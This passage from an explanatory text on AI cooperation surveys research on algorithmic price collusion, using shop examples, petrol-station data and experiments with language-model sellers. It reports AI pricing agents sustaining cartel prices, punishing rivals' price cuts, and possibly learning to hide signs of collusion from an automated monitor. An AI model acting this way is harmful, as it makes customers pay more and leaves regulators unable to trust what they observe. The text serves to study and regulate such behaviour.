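The last two results depend on who pays. In the model, the machines' contributions cost the people nothing. If a person had to fund the machines, each machine's 20 tokens would return only 8 to that person, who would then tell the machines to hold back. Copying would also stop working, because every extra contribution would cost the person more than it returned. In the delegation experiments, agents did spend their owners' money, and most people still chose agents that contributed.

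The simulation can show which behaviour a set of rules rewards, but not how people would respond to it. Each simulated person has a fixed probability of contributing and cannot react to what their partners do, whereas real people often give more when others give more. If people treated machines as they treat other people, the average line for the Zurich students predicts they would give about 9.5 tokens alongside three machines that always gave 20, compared with 4.4 alongside partners who gave 8. But in the experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues, people gave less back to machines that always cooperated, so the true effect may be smaller. The simulation also assumes that machines can observe people's behaviour perfectly.

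The ranking of these rules differs in other evolutionary models. In one based on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, machines that help everyone, including defectors, can produce more human cooperation than machines that help only cooperators if people are slow to copy those who earn more. Machines that help only cooperators do better when people copy quickly. Only experiments with people can show which speed is realistic.

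## When does cooperation between machines harm everyone else?

When Bill and Rose swap caps, nobody else loses anything. When two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, their customers pay for it.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $2 a unit, and each charges either $4 or $6. Twelve customers want one unit each. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Eight of them value the product at $8 and four value it at $5, so those four buy only at the lower price. The shops make these profits:

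| | Second shop charges $6 | Second shop charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop charges $6** | $16 each | First $0, second $24 |
| **First shop charges $4** | First $24, second $0 | $12 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $6. Each shop earns more at $4, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both charge $6 than if both charge $4. If they cooperate, they have formed a cartel, and their joint profit rises from $24 to $32.

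Their customers lose more than the shops gain. At $4, eight customers get a product worth $4 more than they paid, and four get one worth $1 more, for a total benefit of $36. At $6, the eight benefit by only $2 each and the four don't buy, so the total falls to $16. The shops gain $8 and the customers lose $20. The $12 difference comes from the four lost sales, since each of those customers would have paid up to $5 for a product that costs $2 to supply.

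Methods that solve other dilemmas can therefore do harm here. A machine trained on the shops' joint profit would learn to charge $6, and a contract that made an undercutting shop compensate its rival would have the same effect.

### Learning to punish a price cut

Machines can arrive at high prices without any contract. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers with similar products, so the seller with the higher price lost only some of its customers. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. Each seller was a Q-learner that trained on its own profit and could respond to the previous round's prices.

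The learners could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive level. When one of them cut its price, the other punished it with a cut of its own, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. With three or four sellers, prices stayed above the competitive level, though by less.

Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. If sellers changed prices once an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years. Frick (2026, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*) used a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which learns about many similar prices from each result, and needed about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years at that rate. These sellers captured on average only about 30% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, with a range of 10% to 60% between runs.

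### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices from a written instruction, without any training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pairs of GPT-4 sellers, told to maximise long-run profit, quickly reached prices above the competitive level. One prompt warned sellers not to undermine profitability, while another reminded them that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices were much higher with the first prompt, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the first prompt again led to higher prices, but few runs came close to the monopoly price.

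The information sellers receive also affects whether they keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that models which saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high when playing copies of themselves, even when the products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market. Models that received only summaries, and revised their prices less often, moved towards the competitive price. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most.

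Most of these experiments pair copies of one program, but real competitors may buy their software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed four cheap models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model) in markets with four sellers. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds each. In the table, customers' benefit is how much more they value what they buy than they pay for it, as in the shop example.

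| Market | Sellers' joint profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| *All charge the competitive price* | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| *All charge the monopoly price* | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Four Claude | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| One of each | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Four GPT | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Customers would again lose more from a perfect cartel (0.66) than the sellers would gain (0.48). With four GPT sellers, both sellers and customers did badly because prices usually drifted far above the monopoly price, so low profits don't prove that sellers are competing.

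Markets with one seller from each of the four models came close to the competitive result, but mixing models does not reliably protect buyers, since Gemini and Claude together made more than either did in unmixed markets. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing after that. After Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, only the four-model mixture, out of seven mixtures, differed significantly from its unmixed counterparts, and only on one of two tests.

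When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept its prices higher, averaging 1.85 to DeepSeek's 1.79, and the difference was enough to give DeepSeek clearly higher profits. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about a fifth of the time.

### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether pricing software raises prices in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines evidence from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that choose to adopt may differ from others in ways that affect their profits. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which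 are less likely to reflect one station's circumstances.

Adopting the software raised margins only for stations that had competitors. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated the increase at 9%. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations understand their customers, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

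The data record prices, not the rules inside the software, so they can't show whether stations punished each other's cuts. According to Frick, margins took a couple of years to rise, about as long as human sellers have needed to coordinate in another petrol market. Q-learners that started from scratch and changed prices every hour would have needed far longer. It is still unknown whether the stations' software learned the way the simulated sellers did.

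### Learned threats or faults in learning

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who charges less. But prices can also be high because machines have not learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier Q-learners that held back output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and cared only about the current round. Those learners could not have been responding to threats. The memoryless Q-learners that Banchio and Mantegazza studied also cooperated without threats, because they compared outdated estimates.

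*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses another fault, in which sellers estimate demand from their own sales and ignore what rivals charge. If two such sellers happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and may conclude that customers hardly care about price. When the sellers experiment too little, prices can settle near the competitive level, near the cartel level or anywhere in between. However, a seller that takes its rivals' prices into account learns the true demand and earns more. Every seller therefore has a reason to switch, and once they all have, prices become competitive.

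Bichler and colleagues saw something similar when a language model that kept its prices high competed with a learning program that could work out what every possible price would have earned. The program charged slightly less and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped keeping its prices high and both prices collapsed.

Better software should lower high prices if they come from faults like these, but it could make cartels more stable if the prices come from threats. To find out which, researchers need to see how a seller responds to a price cut, including cuts that never happen in normal play.

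Tran and Yu (2026) tested this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. They trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning against three kinds of opponent. Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. Against an opponent that played tit-for-tat, it learned to keep its price high. Against one that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

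Tran and Yu then paired the model trained against tit-for-tat with a copy of itself, and did the same with the one trained against the undercutter. Both pairs charged twice their costs and captured about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. But when the researchers forced a 10% price cut, the sellers trained against tit-for-tat ignored it, and the cut was profitable. These sellers had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. The sellers trained against the undercutter matched the cut, which made it unprofitable. This difference did not show up in the pairs' normal prices and profits.

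Even the second kind of training produced only a weak threat against price cuts. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced pairs that could enforce high prices. Among models that set prices without such training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

Frick's results are also mixed. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests at the end of training. But that figure alone does not measure learned punishment, because it was 41% much earlier in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level and sellers had little to gain from a cut. In the markets where cuts were unprofitable at the end, rivals responded by lowering their prices before both sellers raised them again. Where cuts were profitable, they typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent.

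A threat may also keep prices high even if no other seller has made it. Fish and colleagues added worries about a price war to the notes that GPT-4 sellers wrote for themselves, and prices rose. But models that write about retaliation don't necessarily retaliate. In Tran and Yu's tests, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never carried out either.

### What the law can look for

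Competition law usually targets agreements between competitors, and none of these sellers made one. Lawmakers could instead ban software that punishes price cuts. Such a ban would cover Tran and Yu's sellers trained against the undercutter but not those trained against tit-for-tat, although customers pay the same in both cases. A ban on high prices would cover both, but it would also cover sellers whose software is just bad at setting prices. Regulators would also have to estimate the competitive price.

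A regulator can avoid making that estimate by forcing a price cut in a copy of the market, but it needs access to the software or a realistic replica. Bichler and colleagues add that examining the model and its prompt isn't enough, because the same kind of model can price high or low depending on the data it receives. Liability is also hard to assign. Lee points out that the seller that led prices up may gain little while one that only followed gains the most, so a court could blame different sellers depending on whether it looks for the leader or the biggest winner.

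Regulators might do better to change what sellers earn. Garra compared three remedies for DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers under the prompt that produced higher prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, their prices averaged 0.57 without any remedy. Warning the sellers that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. Deducting a penalty that grew with persistent overcharging reduced it to 0.08, even though the sellers were never told the formula. Adding a third seller that charged random prices near the original competitive price pushed prices below the competitive price for three sellers. Each result rests on only seven runs, and the penalty formula uses the true competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would not know.

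In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also found that penalties worked better than instructions. In their market, two firms decide how much of two products to make, and can avoid competing by taking one each. A written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, but automatic monitoring with warnings, fines and temporary suspensions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The researchers and the monitor both judged collusion by how far the firms had divided the products between them. The firms may therefore have learned partly to avoid showing signs of collusion, and the drop may overstate the benefit to customers.

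### Whose welfare counts

Collective welfare has so far meant the sum of the players' payoffs, which leaves out customers because they aren't players. We could instead judge an outcome by how the worst-off player does, or by the total for everyone affected. The best outcome can depend on which measure we use.

Suppose the second shop's costs rise to $3 a unit while the first shop's stay at $2. The table compares three things that might happen.

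| Outcome | First shop | Second shop | Customers | Shops' total | Worst-off shop | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second shop closes, first charges $6 | 32 | 0 | 16 | **32** | 0 | 48 |
| Both charge $6 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 28 | **12** | 44 |
| Both charge $4 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 6 | **54** |

The shops' total is highest when the cheaper producer takes the whole market, while the worst-off shop does best when the shops share a cartel. Competition is the best outcome only when customers are counted too. It gives the highest total for shops and customers together, and it is also best for the worst-off among them, because it is the only outcome in which everybody gets something.

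Adding up dollars also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Dawes's definition of a social dilemma requires no such comparisons between people, but when cooperation harms people outside the group, we can't judge it without weighing their losses against the players' gains.

The choice affects what a machine learns. Suppose the costs are the original ones and one shop's rival charges $6. A machine that values its rival's profit as much as its own will charge $6 too, because the shops then earn 32 between them instead of 24. If it also gives customers equal weight, it will charge $4, because the total for shops and customers is then 60 instead of 48.

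### Cooperating in some settings and competing in others

A machine may need to cooperate when it shares a fishery and compete when it sets prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a review of ways to prevent collusion that lists the "boundary problem" of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

A machine can't tell from the players' payoffs alone whether cooperation harms anyone else, because the shops face the same kind of dilemma as Bill and Rose. It would also have to know who else its choice affects and by how much. The language-model sellers in these experiments saw prices and their own sales and profits, but nobody told them how demand depended on price, so they could not easily work out what customers lost.

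A simpler approach is to decide by setting, so that machines compete with rival sellers or bidders but cooperate with colleagues. This works in clear cases, but some behaviour is both helpful and harmful. If two fishing companies agree to catch less, they protect the stock but make fish more expensive. In markets like the one Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used, each firm can make one of the two products more cheaply. If each firm makes only that product, costs fall, but customers have only one seller for each product.

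Recognising a cartel may not stop a machine from joining one. In Lee's experiment, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek used some form of the word "collude" in 21% to 34% of the notes they wrote while setting prices. Such notes may not reveal why a model acts as it does, but they suggest that these models had the concept of collusion. Sellers also have little reason to correct a machine that mistakes a cartel for harmless cooperation, because they profit from the mistake. Someone who does not share in the profits probably has to decide where machines should compete, and check that they do.
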